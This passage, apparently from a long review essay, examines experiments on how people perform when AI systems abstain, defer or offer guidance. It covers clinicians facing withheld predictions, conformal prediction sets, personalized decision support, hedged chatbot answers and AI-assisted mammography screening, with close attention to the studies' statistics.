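Other medical images produced weaker effects. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested 25 novices and 21 medical professionals on pictures of blood cells, some of them blasts, which can be a sign of leukemia. When the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to report one if they had feedback, but neither changed significantly without it. *How one block of trials influences the next* found much the same pattern in a large online sample judging skin lesions. An unbalanced batch might therefore do less harm, or a different kind of harm, to professionals reading scans than to Prolific users sorting galaxies.

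### Telling people about the mix

Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning users that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. They did not test this, but earlier experiments on rare targets tested something similar.

A general warning may not stop people's standards from shifting. Levari and colleagues told some participants that blue dots would "definitely decrease", and those participants still began to call purple dots blue. Asking others to keep their standard constant, and paying some of them to do so, didn't remove the effect either.

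Giving people exact figures does seem to change their answers, but it can shift them too far in the opposite direction. In an experiment described by Trueblood (2022), 57 undergraduates identified blast cells in blood. After balanced practice, one group saw 10% blasts and another saw 90%, the same proportions as in the unbalanced galaxy batches. People missed more blasts when blasts were rare and raised more false alarms when they were common. This is the classic prevalence effect, and the opposite of what the galaxy participants did. According to a 2025 blood-cell paper by Lyu and colleagues, the researchers had told participants the share of blasts at the start of each block and gave no feedback on individual answers. The experiment is therefore close to the galaxy experiment with the proposed remedy added, though it used different images and more training.

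Whether this would be an improvement depends on which errors matter. A participant with the balanced group's sensitivity who knew that 90% of the galaxies were smooth, and cared only about accuracy, could score about 91%, far better than 65%. But they would recognize only about 17% of the non-smooth galaxies, compared with 86% for people who didn't know the mix. That may be acceptable for a catalog of galaxies, but a warning that raised radiologists' accuracy by making them miss most patients with collapsed lungs would do serious harm.

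An alternative is to change the mix of cases. Lyu and colleagues suggested in 2021 that hospitals could slip cases with known answers into a clinician's workload and give immediate feedback on those. However, this adds work. If 90 of 100 deferred cases belong to one class, balancing the batch takes 80 extra cases of the other class, so people would have to judge 180 cases to decide 100.

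## A randomized study of clinicians whose AI withholds predictions

Each case in the experiments on photographs, galaxies and faces needed a single answer, but a hospital patient can have several illnesses at once, so an AI can give a prediction for one and abstain on another. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, which they first posted in August 2025 and later revised and retitled. They asked 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat patients described in short written cases. When the AI abstained on a condition that needed treatment, clinicians left it untreated more often than they had without AI.

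The experiment directly tests the assumption behind clinical replays such as the ARDS calculation. (Michael Sjoding worked on both.)

### Nine patients, three possible causes

All the patients had acute respiratory failure, a sudden and serious difficulty breathing. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient may have one, several or none of these. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (which remove excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for COPD. A clinician therefore makes three treatment decisions for every patient.

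The researchers wrote 45 cases from real patients' records, each with the medical history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. At least four physicians reviewed each patient's record and rated how likely each cause was, to establish the correct diagnoses. A treatment decision counted as correct if it matched the resulting diagnosis.

The participants came from hospitals in nine US states, and nearly all of them practiced hospital medicine. Each received a $50 gift card for completing nine cases, which took about 20 minutes. They saw the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a tool scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant the condition was likely. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. In both groups, three of the six patients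 had at least one prediction the researchers had marked for withholding. The clinician always made the final decision, so the study used the advisory workflow.

A real selective prediction system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, but Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to identify them. Their mechanism withheld the AI's wrong predictions, plus enough correct ones that about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. (According to the main text, it withheld every wrong prediction, but according to an appendix, only about 91% of the displayed predictions were correct.) This lets the study examine how clinicians react to abstention without depending on the quality of any particular deferral rule. But no working system is nearly as accurate at choosing which predictions to withhold. The camera-trap and ARDS models' predictions were correct in nearly 60% of their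 low-confidence cases, compared with the 11% here.

The researchers also tried to rule out simple misunderstanding. They asked clinicians in the abstention group what a deferral meant and gave three options: the tool believed the condition was absent, it believed the condition was present, or it "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Clinicians could not continue until they chose the third option.

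### Fewer needless treatments, as many missed ones

The main results cover only the predictions marked for withholding. They compare clinicians' decisions on those conditions with no AI, with the mostly wrong prediction on screen, and with the deferral message in its place. These are the figures for treatment in the revised version:

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
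| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Out of 100 patients who need a particular treatment, 31 don't get it when the clinician works without AI, 41 don't when the clinician sees a wrong AI prediction, and 42 don't when the AI abstains. Out of 100 patients who don't need the treatment, 40 get it anyway without AI, 55 when the clinician sees a wrong prediction, and 41 when the AI abstains. Abstaining therefore removed almost all of the extra overtreatment that wrong predictions caused, but none of the extra undertreatment.

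Abstaining is clearly better than showing a wrong prediction. With equal numbers of patients who do and don't need the treatment, it prevents 14 needless treatments for each additional missed treatment, which could easily be noise. But abstaining looks worse than using no AI, with 11 more missed treatments per 100 and no benefit in return. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure.

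Abstention recovered only 5 of the 12 percentage points of accuracy lost to wrong predictions. The remaining 7-point gap between abstention and no AI is not statistically significant. It may also be a little smaller than it looks, because error rates of 42% and 41% imply an accuracy of 58% or 59%, not 55%. The figures probably don't match because the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each outcome.

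The tool helped on the conditions where the AI did give a prediction. In the study's first version, treatment accuracy on those conditions was 77% without AI, 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the abstention group. On the conditions marked for withholding, accuracy in the same version fell from 64% without AI to 58% with abstention. With a gain of 6 points on the displayed predictions and a loss of 6 on the withheld ones, the tool improves treatment accuracy overall as long as it abstains on fewer than half of the conditions. If it abstained on a quarter of them, clinicians would gain about 3 points over working without AI. If it showed everything, they would gain almost nothing, because the harm from the wrong predictions on that quarter would cancel the help from the rest.

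That calculation depends on the nearly perfect selection mechanism. In the camera-trap system, 58% of the withheld predictions would have been right. In the first version, predictions that were 11% correct lowered treatment accuracy by 11 points and correct predictions raised it by 4, which implies that a wrong prediction lowers it by about 13. If the withheld predictions here were right as often as in the camera-trap system, showing them would lower treatment accuracy by about 3 points (0.58 × 4 − 0.42 × 13), while abstaining lowers it by 6. A hospital with a realistic deferral rule might therefore get better treatment decisions by showing doubtful predictions than by replacing them with this message. For diagnoses, the same arithmetic gives a loss of about 2 points whether predictions are shown or withheld. These estimates are rough and assume that correct predictions help as much on hard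 conditions as on easy ones, but they suggest that the study's comparison is unusually favorable to hiding predictions.

### How the two versions differ

Jabbour and colleagues preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Their primary outcome was diagnostic accuracy. The paper's first version focused mostly on diagnoses and reported that treatments followed the same trends. The revised version presents treatments in the main text and moves diagnoses to an appendix.

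| Outcome | Version | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | first | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | revised | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | both | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | first | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Treatment accuracy | first | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Treatment accuracy | revised | 62% | 50% | 55% |

The two versions report on the same clinicians. The revised analysis also allows for differences among the three conditions, which probably explains the small changes in the numbers. It made the estimates less certain, widening the 95% confidence interval for treatment accuracy without AI from 54–73% to 47–75%.

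The researchers had predicted that clinicians would be no less accurate with abstention than without AI. Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered outcome, differed by only a point or two between the two conditions. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a 10-point drop in accuracy and a recovery to baseline, and they found both. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the rise was not statistically significant.

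The evidence that abstention does harm therefore comes from missed treatments. The researchers say they changed the emphasis because treatments are what ultimately affect patients. That is a good reason, but they already knew the results when they made the change. The study compares abstention with no AI on accuracy, false negatives and false positives, for both diagnoses and treatments. Of these six comparisons, only the one for missed treatments is significant. At the study's 5% threshold, six independent comparisons would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. These six overlap, so the true risk is somewhat lower.

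The effect is still more likely to be real than not, because missed diagnoses and missed treatments both rose, and the rise in missed treatments was significant in both versions. The size of the effect is less certain, because a result that researchers highlight as the only significant one is usually an overestimate. The 7-point rise in missed diagnoses may be a better guide than the 11-point rise in missed treatments.

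Later papers haven't always kept this distinction. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on calibrating the confidence of medical AI models, cites the study as showing that clinicians told of an abstention "miss more diagnoses and treatments than with no model at all". Only the claim about treatments has statistical support. The mistake is understandable because the discussion in the study's first version used similar wording.

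### Did clinicians take a missing prediction to mean "absent"?

One explanation that Jabbour and colleagues consider is that clinicians who saw no score for a condition, such as heart failure, concluded that the patient didn't have it. The error rates offer some support. Clinicians missed about as many treatments when they saw the deferral message (42%) as when the model wrongly called a present condition unlikely (41%).

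The knowledge check is only weak evidence against this, because a clinician who has to pick the right definition before continuing may still not apply it 15 minutes later. Wolczynski and colleagues took more care over wording in their experiment on financial advice. Before the main study, they tested successive drafts of their instructions on 360 people until readers understood them well.

If clinicians did read a missing score as "absent", they were mistaken, because about half of the withheld conditions were present. In the hospital data that the researchers used to set the tool's thresholds, the conditions were less common, at 31% for pneumonia, 22% for heart failure and 8% for COPD. An abstention should therefore have made a clinician more suspicious that the condition was present.

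In a recent mammography experiment, the absence of a mark on the screen really did mean that the AI had found nothing. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, ten readers examined 60 cases, first unaided and then with AI six weeks later. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they looked at those cases slightly less intently. Here too the unaided reading came first, so something besides the AI may have changed between rounds. On healthy cases where the AI had wrongly marked something, readers raised fewer false alarms with AI than without it, as if they had become more cautious about reporting anything.

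If clinicians merely became more reluctant to report a condition, misses would rise and false positives would fall, with no change in their ability to tell present from absent. The signal detection formula from the galaxy study measures that ability (0 is guessing):

| Ability to tell present from absent | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
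| Treatments | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When the AI withheld predictions, clinicians were just as good at telling the conditions apart but less willing to say that one was present, so they missed more and raised fewer false alarms. This is what would happen if they read a missing score as "absent." It also explains how diagnostic accuracy could stay almost the same while behavior changed.

The treatments do not match it. Missed treatments rose by 11 points, but needless treatments didn't fall at all, so clinicians seem to have become worse at choosing whom to treat. A belief that withheld conditions are probably absent should have spared some patients unnecessary drugs. Either something else was also going on, or the treatment figures are noisy. (Calculating ability from group averages is crude, and the intervals around all of these rates are wide.)

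### Other explanations

Seeing predictions for some diagnoses may also have made clinicians pay less attention to the ones on which the AI abstained. If the tool gives pneumonia a score of 85 and abstains on heart failure, the clinician already has an explanation for the patient's breathing trouble and may not look hard for another. Jabbour and colleagues describe this as availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. This effect could not have occurred in the camera-trap experiment by Bondi and colleagues, where each picture had only one prediction to show or hide.

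*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) offers indirect support from eye tracking. Radiologists reading mammograms with AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Their accuracy improved overall, so directing attention is often useful, but it becomes a problem when something important is in the part that gets less attention, which is where the clinician study deliberately put the withheld conditions.

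The survey data could test this explanation. If visible predictions draw attention away from missing ones, clinicians should miss a condition whose prediction is withheld more often when the tool rates one of the other two conditions as likely than when it rates both as unlikely. If clinicians read a missing score as "absent", the effect should be the same in both cases.

Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the message made cases seem harder. Clinicians rated the difficulty of each case on a four-point scale, and the average rose from 1.17 without AI to 1.20 with wrong predictions and 1.27 with abstention. The 0.1-point rise with abstention is reliable but small. The researchers propose that clinicians think more slowly and analytically about cases that seem harder, and they cite research in which clinicians made more diagnostic errors when they thought that way. But the two groups took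 almost the same time to complete the survey, with medians of 19 and 20 minutes. Bondi and colleagues also used much the same idea to explain why people did better with a deferral notice. Because the idea has been used to explain both an improvement and a decline, it isn't worth much until somebody measures how people's thinking changes.

### Training and experience with AI

The first version split the results by length of medical training. About a quarter of the participants were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, who train for less time than physicians.

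| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic accuracy** | | | |
| Assistants and nurse practitioners | 72% | 51% | 66% |
| Physicians | 65% | 59% | 63% |
| **Treatment accuracy** | | | |
| Assistants and nurse practitioners | 68% | 51% | 63% |
| Physicians | 63% | 54% | 56% |

Wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 17 points among the assistants and nurse practitioners, and abstention restored 12 of those points. Physicians lost only 9 points to wrong predictions, and abstention restored just 2. Physicians also missed slightly more diagnoses when the AI abstained (48%) than when it showed a wrong prediction (43%). If these differences are real, abstention mostly helps the people whom a wrong prediction would mislead.

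That is very uncertain, because each group had only a little over 30 assistants and nurse practitioners. The researchers didn't test the split for significance because they had too few participants. The confidence interval for how often the assistants and nurse practitioners treated patients needlessly when the AI abstained runs from 8% to 50%.

The revised version adds a split by experience with AI, and its abstract says that missed treatments rose particularly among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice. Only 78 of the 259 said they had. People new to such tools are plausibly more likely to misread a deferral, and if that is the cause, training might fix it. But this comparison is also exploratory and untested. Clinicians who had used AI also differed from the others in age, gender and role, so any difference in missed treatments may have nothing to do with experience with AI.

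The financial experiment provides better evidence that reactions to abstention vary between people. Wolczynski and colleagues predicted in advance that people who considered themselves skilled would respond more favorably to an abstaining adviser than others would. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016) and remained so with a stricter cutoff for who counted as skilled. However, the participants were lay people, and confidence in one's financial skills is different from experience with clinical AI.

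### Order, notice and setting

The three cases without AI always came first. The later cases had about the same mix of hard and easy patients, but clinicians may have been more tired by then, or in more of a hurry to finish. Missed treatments rose by almost the same amount in both groups, 10 points with wrong predictions and 11 with abstention. Wrong predictions and abstention could happen to have effects of similar size, but working through a long survey could also explain both rises.

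Tiredness isn't a perfect explanation either. For conditions the AI predicted correctly, missed treatments fell from 29% in the early cases to 22% in the later ones in both groups, although the correct predictions could have hidden some decline in the clinicians' own performance. A clinician who was just ticking fewer boxes by the end would also have ordered fewer needless treatments.

Only the comparison between the two groups that saw the AI is randomized, but every p-value in the paper compares one of those groups with the cases without AI. Testing the two groups directly against each other would give a firmer answer on whether abstaining is better than showing wrong predictions, but it could not settle whether abstaining is worse than having no AI. Answering that second question would require another group of clinicians who worked through all nine cases without AI.

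The study also had no group in which the model withheld predictions without a message, so the notice $n$ and the visible output $o$ in the invariance assumption changed together. Clinicians who saw "the model defers to you" about heart failure also saw scores for other conditions, and either the message or the scores could have affected their decision. A hospital could reword or remove the message if it caused the harm, but rewording would help little if the visible scores were the cause, and the hospital might instead have to hide all three predictions whenever it hid one.

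Two smaller problems probably don't matter. Because of a survey error, some clinicians saw the same patient twice, once without AI and once with it, but removing the repeats made no difference to the results. The researchers also excluded 13 people who finished suspiciously fast at an odd hour and did not reply to questions about their medical training.

The effect could be larger or smaller on a ward than in the survey. A clinician there can order another test, ask a colleague, or start a treatment and stop it the next day if the patient doesn't respond, so some of the missed treatments might be caught within hours. But a busy clinician might give a withheld condition even less thought than someone filling in a survey. Staff who used the tool every day would also learn what its deferrals meant. The clinicians in the study had little chance to learn this, because they saw only three patients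 with a withheld prediction.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication. Theorists have begun to work on the general problem. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) treats what a person sees when the system defers as something for the system to optimize.

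## User studies of systems that offer help when they abstain

In the respiratory failure study, clinicians got only a one-line message on the conditions where the AI abstained, and they missed more treatments for those conditions than they had without AI. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, had already objected that learning to defer leaves the expert "entirely unassisted" once the model defers. Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, add that the decisions left to the expert are typically the hardest.

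That last point applies best to systems that defer whenever the model is unsure. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, the system instead gave people pictures that suited them, but they still got about 16% wrong. Help might have prevented a few of those errors.

A model's best guesses are least reliable on the cases where it abstains, and seeing these guesses made people less accurate in the camera-trap experiment. Researchers have therefore tried to give people other help that is less misleading than a doubtful answer but more useful than no help.

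### Arguments instead of answers

Banerjee and colleagues propose "learning to guide", in which a person makes every decision and the model supplies text to guide them. In their 2024 system, one model writes descriptions of chest X-rays. A second model, trained on a small set of rated decisions, predicts how good a diagnosis will be given the description. The researchers then train the first model to write descriptions that the second model scores highly, while keeping the text close to real radiology reports.

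The "expert" who read the descriptions and made the diagnoses was a neural network, so no person took part in the test. The second model's rating of the text was 0.31 with ordinary further training and 4.26 with the new method, but the simulated expert's F1 score only rose from 26.2 to 27.4. (F1 is high only if the expert finds most of the conditions that are present and raises few false alarms.) The rating rose greatly while the diagnoses hardly improved, which suggests that the method mostly changed the text in ways that raised its rating but didn't help the expert.

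Learning to guide also lacks the main advantage of deferral, because people still have to decide every case. Banerjee and colleagues accept that it requires more of people, but argue that high-stakes decisions need a human in control anyway.

Their follow-up work has been slow to include tests with real doctors. *MedGellan* (2025) leaves those tests to future work. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfGuide, a system that flags possible conditions on a chest X-ray and writes arguments for and against each one. The study used two language models in place of doctors. With the arguments, F1 rose from 47.1 to 50.8 for GPT-4o-mini and from 42.3 to 48.9 for Qwen3-VL.

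The averages do not show a serious failure in detecting edema, or fluid in the lungs. Of 78 scans showing edema, GPT-4o-mini caught 63 when it saw only the image and 31 when it also had the arguments. One likely cause is that the instructions required the most likely alternative explanation for every flagged condition, so even a correct flag came with a reason to reject it.

ConfGuide also doesn't let the doctor review conditions that it has marked as absent, so its arguments can't help with any that it misses. Banerjee and colleagues chose a setting that allows the filter to miss up to 45% of the conditions present in a scan, on average, and it missed 43% in testing. In a preliminary study, two clinicians made 15 decisions each, with help on some conditions and not on others. The researchers say that reliable conclusions require a large human study.

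### Guidance attached to deferred cases

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, keep the split workflow and add guidance only where the model defers. Their language model takes a written report of a spinal MRI scan and estimates the probability $p$ that a nerve passage is narrowed at a particular place. Its confidence is $2|p-0.5|$, which is 0 at fifty-fifty and 1 at certainty. The system classifies the high-confidence cases itself and sends the rest to a person, with the main reason to think the narrowing is present and the main reason to think it isn't.

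In a pilot study, 20 people with biomedical backgrounds but no specialty in spinal disorders judged the 30 test cases on which the model was least certain, about 5% of the total. They first learned how accurate the model was and saw examples of its output. They then answered each case. They saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's, and could then change their answer or keep it.

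All 20 people were more accurate after guidance than before, and on average they were also more accurate than the model. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right (p < 0.01), so they didn't just give in to it. When a person disagrees with a wrong model on a yes-or-no question, the person is already right, so guidance can't raise accuracy on those cases. Strong and colleagues say that the guidance helped even when the model was wrong, which can only mean that people kept their correct answers.

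Even that would be valuable. In the camera-trap experiment, people seemed about equally ready to follow right and wrong predictions. If they can tell the two apart, the earlier formula for the effect of showing a prediction needs separate switching rates, $s_r$ when the model is right and $s_w$ when it is wrong:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = q(1-a)\,s_r-(1-q)\,b\,s_w.$$

If the camera-trap participants had been twice as likely to follow a correct prediction as a wrong one, the break-even point, the model accuracy above which showing predictions helps, would have been about 48% instead of 64%. The model was right on 57.7% of the pictures it deferred, so showing its predictions on them would then have helped.

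Arguments could plausibly have this effect when people can check them. A reader who sees "the report mentions narrowing at this level" can go back to the relevant sentence in the report, but a claim about a dim shape in a photograph is harder to check.

But the pilot doesn't show that the arguments caused the result. People saw them only after learning that the model disagreed, and that alone could have made them reread the report more carefully. A better test would randomly assign people to three groups: one that gets only a deferral notice, one that is also told that the model disagrees, and one that gets the arguments too. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw any guidance, which may have protected them from being drawn toward the model's view. A system that displays its arguments along with the deferred case would remove that protection.

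Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, let the system choose whether to decide alone, defer, or defer with AI guidance. They used readings of 324 chest X-rays by radiologists who worked both with and without AI assistance. Each radiologist had read a different selection of scans, so the researchers pooled the readings and treated them as one radiologist's.

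| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone (pooled) | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologist with AI guidance (pooled) | 92.3% |
| AI or unguided radiologist, chosen by the system | 92.0% |
| Any of the three, chosen by the system | 97.5% |

The three-way system deferred about 38% of decisions. This is still a replay, but a better one than usual because the guided answers came from people who had seen AI output. For two larger X-ray collections, where the three-way system also did best, the researchers simulated the guided answers. None of the radiologists was told that a system had selected a case because they needed help with it.

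The size of the gain may be overstated. The system reached 97.5% even when its only input was the name of the condition, such as an enlarged heart, without the scan or the AI's output. It was therefore learning which reader to use for each of 14 conditions rather than which scans call for guidance. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two-way system did no better than the AI alone because it overfitted to quirks of the training data. But a system that only chooses between two readers for each of 14 conditions has little room to overfit. The two-way system may instead have trained badly, which would make the third option look more valuable than it is.

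### A short list of possible answers

A model that is too uncertain to give one answer may still be able to rule out most of the possible answers. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, tested this with conformal prediction, which makes lists that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. In its simplest form, the method takes cases with known answers, records the probability the model gave each correct answer, and sets a cutoff that 90% of those probabilities exceed. For a new picture, the list includes every answer above the cutoff. If the cutoff is 8% and the model gives otter 50%, seal 30%, beaver 12% and everything else less than 8%, the list is otter, seal, beaver.

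A few very confusing pictures can lower the cutoff and make all the lists longer. On a task with 100 kinds of object, one standard model produced lists of more than 15 answers for a fifth of the pictures. Babbar and colleagues therefore defer some pictures without giving a list and set the cutoff using the rest. Deferring 20% of pictures cut the average list from 3.75 answers to 2.36.

They first compared lists with single guesses, without any deferral. Thirty people in two groups classified 18 pictures. On six of these, the model's top guess was wrong but its list contained the right answer. Despite this advantage for the lists, both groups got 76% right, but the people with lists trusted the model more (8.0 against 5.9 on a ten-point scale) and found it more useful.

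A further experiment split 60 people between full-length lists on all 15 pictures and shorter lists on 12 of them, with no list on the other three. The figures for those three follow from the reported averages:

| Pictures | Full-length lists on all | Shorter lists, with deferral |
|---|---|---|
| 12 with a list in both groups | 81% | 88% |
| 3 deferred in one group | about 11% | about 28% |
| All 15 | 67% | 76% |

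The overall difference is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the difference on the 12 pictures is just short of significance (p = 0.058). Shorter lists account for about three-fifths of the gain, and withholding lists on the three deferred pictures accounts for the rest.

Those three pictures allow a direct comparison between help and no help on deferred cases, and people did better without help. But Babbar and colleagues had picked pictures whose lists didn't contain the right answer, so anyone who trusted the list was bound to be wrong. In practice, lists for deferred pictures would sometimes contain the right answer. Even the unassisted group got only about 28% of these pictures right, which is poor for cases that a deferral system hands to people, though three pictures are far too few to judge the system by. Everyone had a list for the other 12 pictures, so the experiment doesn't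 show whether a short list is better than none.

### Choosing the help for each person

Some people need help with cases that others find easy. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) built Modiste, a tool that learns which form of help suits each person as they work. In the more successful version, the tool averages the person's errors on the most similar cases they have already done with each form of help. It then picks the form with the lowest expected error, with some allowance for trying forms it has rarely used. "No help" is one of the options, so the tool can learn to abstain for one person and advise another on the same question.

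Eighty people from Prolific tested Modiste. Thirty of them classified 100 animal pictures each, alone, with a model's prediction, or with a summary of other people's answers. The researchers had corrupted the pictures so that each kind of help was reliable for some animals and unreliable for others. The better version of Modiste led to fewer errors than every fixed arrangement, including a policy based on what worked for most people (p < 0.001). This shows that Modiste can find a pattern when one exists, but the researchers created this pattern themselves, and each arrangement had only five participants.

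The other 50 people each answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from a language model. Modiste did better than never showing the model's answers (p < 0.01) but no better than always showing them. Most participants did better with the model's answers, so there was little to gain from hiding them. Modiste did often learn to hide them on mathematics, the model's weak subject, particularly from participants who were good at mathematics. The language model dates from 2022. With current models, an average participant would do better alone on very few questions of this kind.

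The results come from each person's last ten answers, which gives Modiste time to learn but leaves only 50 or 100 answers per arrangement. Bhatt and colleagues also told participants after every question whether their answer, and any help they saw, had been right. Modiste needs this feedback to learn, and it would learn far more slowly on a hospital ward, where the correct answer to a hard case may arrive days later or not at all.

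The group without help isn't a test of plain abstention either, because its members worked alone on everything, easy or hard, and nobody told them that a model had withheld an answer.

### Asking the user for more

A model is sometimes unsure because the request is unclear. If someone asks a photo editor to crop "the vase on the left" and there are three vases, another person would be no better able to decide, but the user can describe the vase again. Lemmer, Guo and Corso call this deferred inference. Here "deferred" means that the model postpones its decision, rather than handing it over as in learning to defer.

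*Hazy Oracles in Deep Learning* (Lemmer, 2023) gives a simple method for combining the descriptions. The model turns each description into a probability for every object in the picture. It then multiplies each object's probabilities across descriptions and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if "the vase on the left" gives three vases probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and "the tall blue one" gives them 50%, 10% and 40%, the products are 0.25, 0.04 and 0.04. After rescaling, the first vase has a probability of about 76%, compared with 50% from either description alone.

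The multiplication treats the descriptions as independent evidence. An annoyed user who types "the vase on the left" again adds no new information, but still raises the model's confidence in the first vase from 50% to about 60%. After enough repetitions, the model's confidence approaches certainty, whether or not that is the right vase. In replays with stored descriptions and video annotations, asking for more input cut errors by as much as 49%. Those replays couldn't test how people reword a request after the model has failed to understand it.

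In *Human-Centered Deferred Inference*, Lemmer, Guo and Corso (2023) studied 25 people using a system that either cropped an object from a picture based on the person's description or asked for another description. The results depended on the user as well as the model, and the researchers argue that the rule for when to ask should reflect both. With the same confidence cutoff, the system could constantly interrupt someone who writes vague descriptions but rarely interrupt someone who writes precise ones. Their two procedures for setting the cutoff did at least as well as equivalent procedures that use much larger datasets. According to Lemmer, one measure was how closely each procedure hit a target rate of questions, such as one request in ten. This measure is useful for controlling interruptions, but it doesn't show whether asking again is better than letting the person crop the picture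 by hand.

### Language models that express doubt or decline

Chatbots can admit uncertainty and still answer. In an early experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, with or without replies from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the replies included a first-person hedge like the one in the title, people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately than people who saw replies without the hedge. They seem to have been more accurate because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

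A hedged answer is much like the camera-trap message that combined a deferral notice with a prediction, and it had a similar effect on wrong answers. But both systems still gave an answer, so neither result shows how people respond when a chatbot declines to give one.

When a chatbot declines to answer, its user can answer from memory, look elsewhere, reword the question or give up, whereas a participant in a labeling experiment has to answer every question. There is little evidence on how often people choose each option. Wolczynski and colleagues' financial experiment included missing advice, but its results concern people's mental burden and whether they accepted the AI's later advice.

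The division could easily determine whether declining is a good idea. In a hypothetical example, 100 people ask a question the model would guess correctly 60% of the time.

| What people do when the model declines | People | Share who end up right | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Check another source | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| Reword until the model answers | 20 | 55% | 11 |
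| Give up | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 55 |

If everyone would otherwise have accepted the guess, declining costs five right answers. But if 20 of the people who answered from memory had checked another source instead, the total would be 61, and declining would be slightly better. A refusal that suggests where to look could therefore be worth more than one that only apologizes. (Counting the people who give up as wrong is also harsh, since someone who doesn't act on a bad answer may be better off than someone who does.)

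Rewording a question can undo the abstention. If each new wording has an independent 30% chance of getting an answer out of the model, about two-thirds of people who try three new wordings will get an answer to a question the model had good reason to decline. A benchmark that includes each question only once and counts suitable refusals may measure the model's judgment well, but it would not detect these answers.

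### Comparisons with plain abstention

Most of these studies compare one form of help with another, or with people's own earlier answers.

| Form of help | People tested | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments on deferred cases (Strong and colleagues) | 20 | the same people's answers before the arguments |
| Arguments on flagged conditions (Banerjee and colleagues) | 2 | preliminary study only |
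| Short lists, with some cases deferred (Babbar and colleagues) | 60 | longer lists on every case |
| Help chosen for each person (Bhatt and colleagues) | 80 | fixed help, or none at all |
| Requests for another description (Lemmer and colleagues) | 25 | no group that took over the task |

None of these forms of help has beaten plain abstention in a direct comparison, where some people get the help and others get only a deferral notice on the same cases. Modiste comes closest. People did better with it than alone on both tasks, but no model had abstained when they worked alone. Hedged answers from language models have beaten confident ones, but that is not a comparison with plain abstention either.

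In direct tests, giving people extra information on deferred cases has not worked better than deferring without it. But the camera-trap predictions, the probabilities in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment and Babbar and colleagues' lists all gave people the model's answer in some form, without reasons they could check. Strong and colleagues' arguments included such reasons, so they are the most promising candidate for a direct test.

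## Evidence from screening programs and other systems in use

In most of these experiments a wrong answer harmed nobody, and participants usually finished within half an hour. Breast cancer screening provides evidence from routine work on real patients. In many European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and recall the woman for more tests if they find something suspicious. Only about six women in a thousand turn out to have cancer, so software that could sort the scans would save radiologists a lot of work.

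PRAIM in Germany and MASAI in Sweden are two large studies of such software in national screening programs. In both, at least one radiologist still reads every scan, so neither uses the split workflow.

### PRAIM: scans without a tag

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tags the least suspicious scans, a little over half, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If the radiologist judges one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be clear, a "safety net" alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again. The software abstains on the rest. At first, a radiologist can't tell those scans from the highly suspicious ones, because neither group is tagged.

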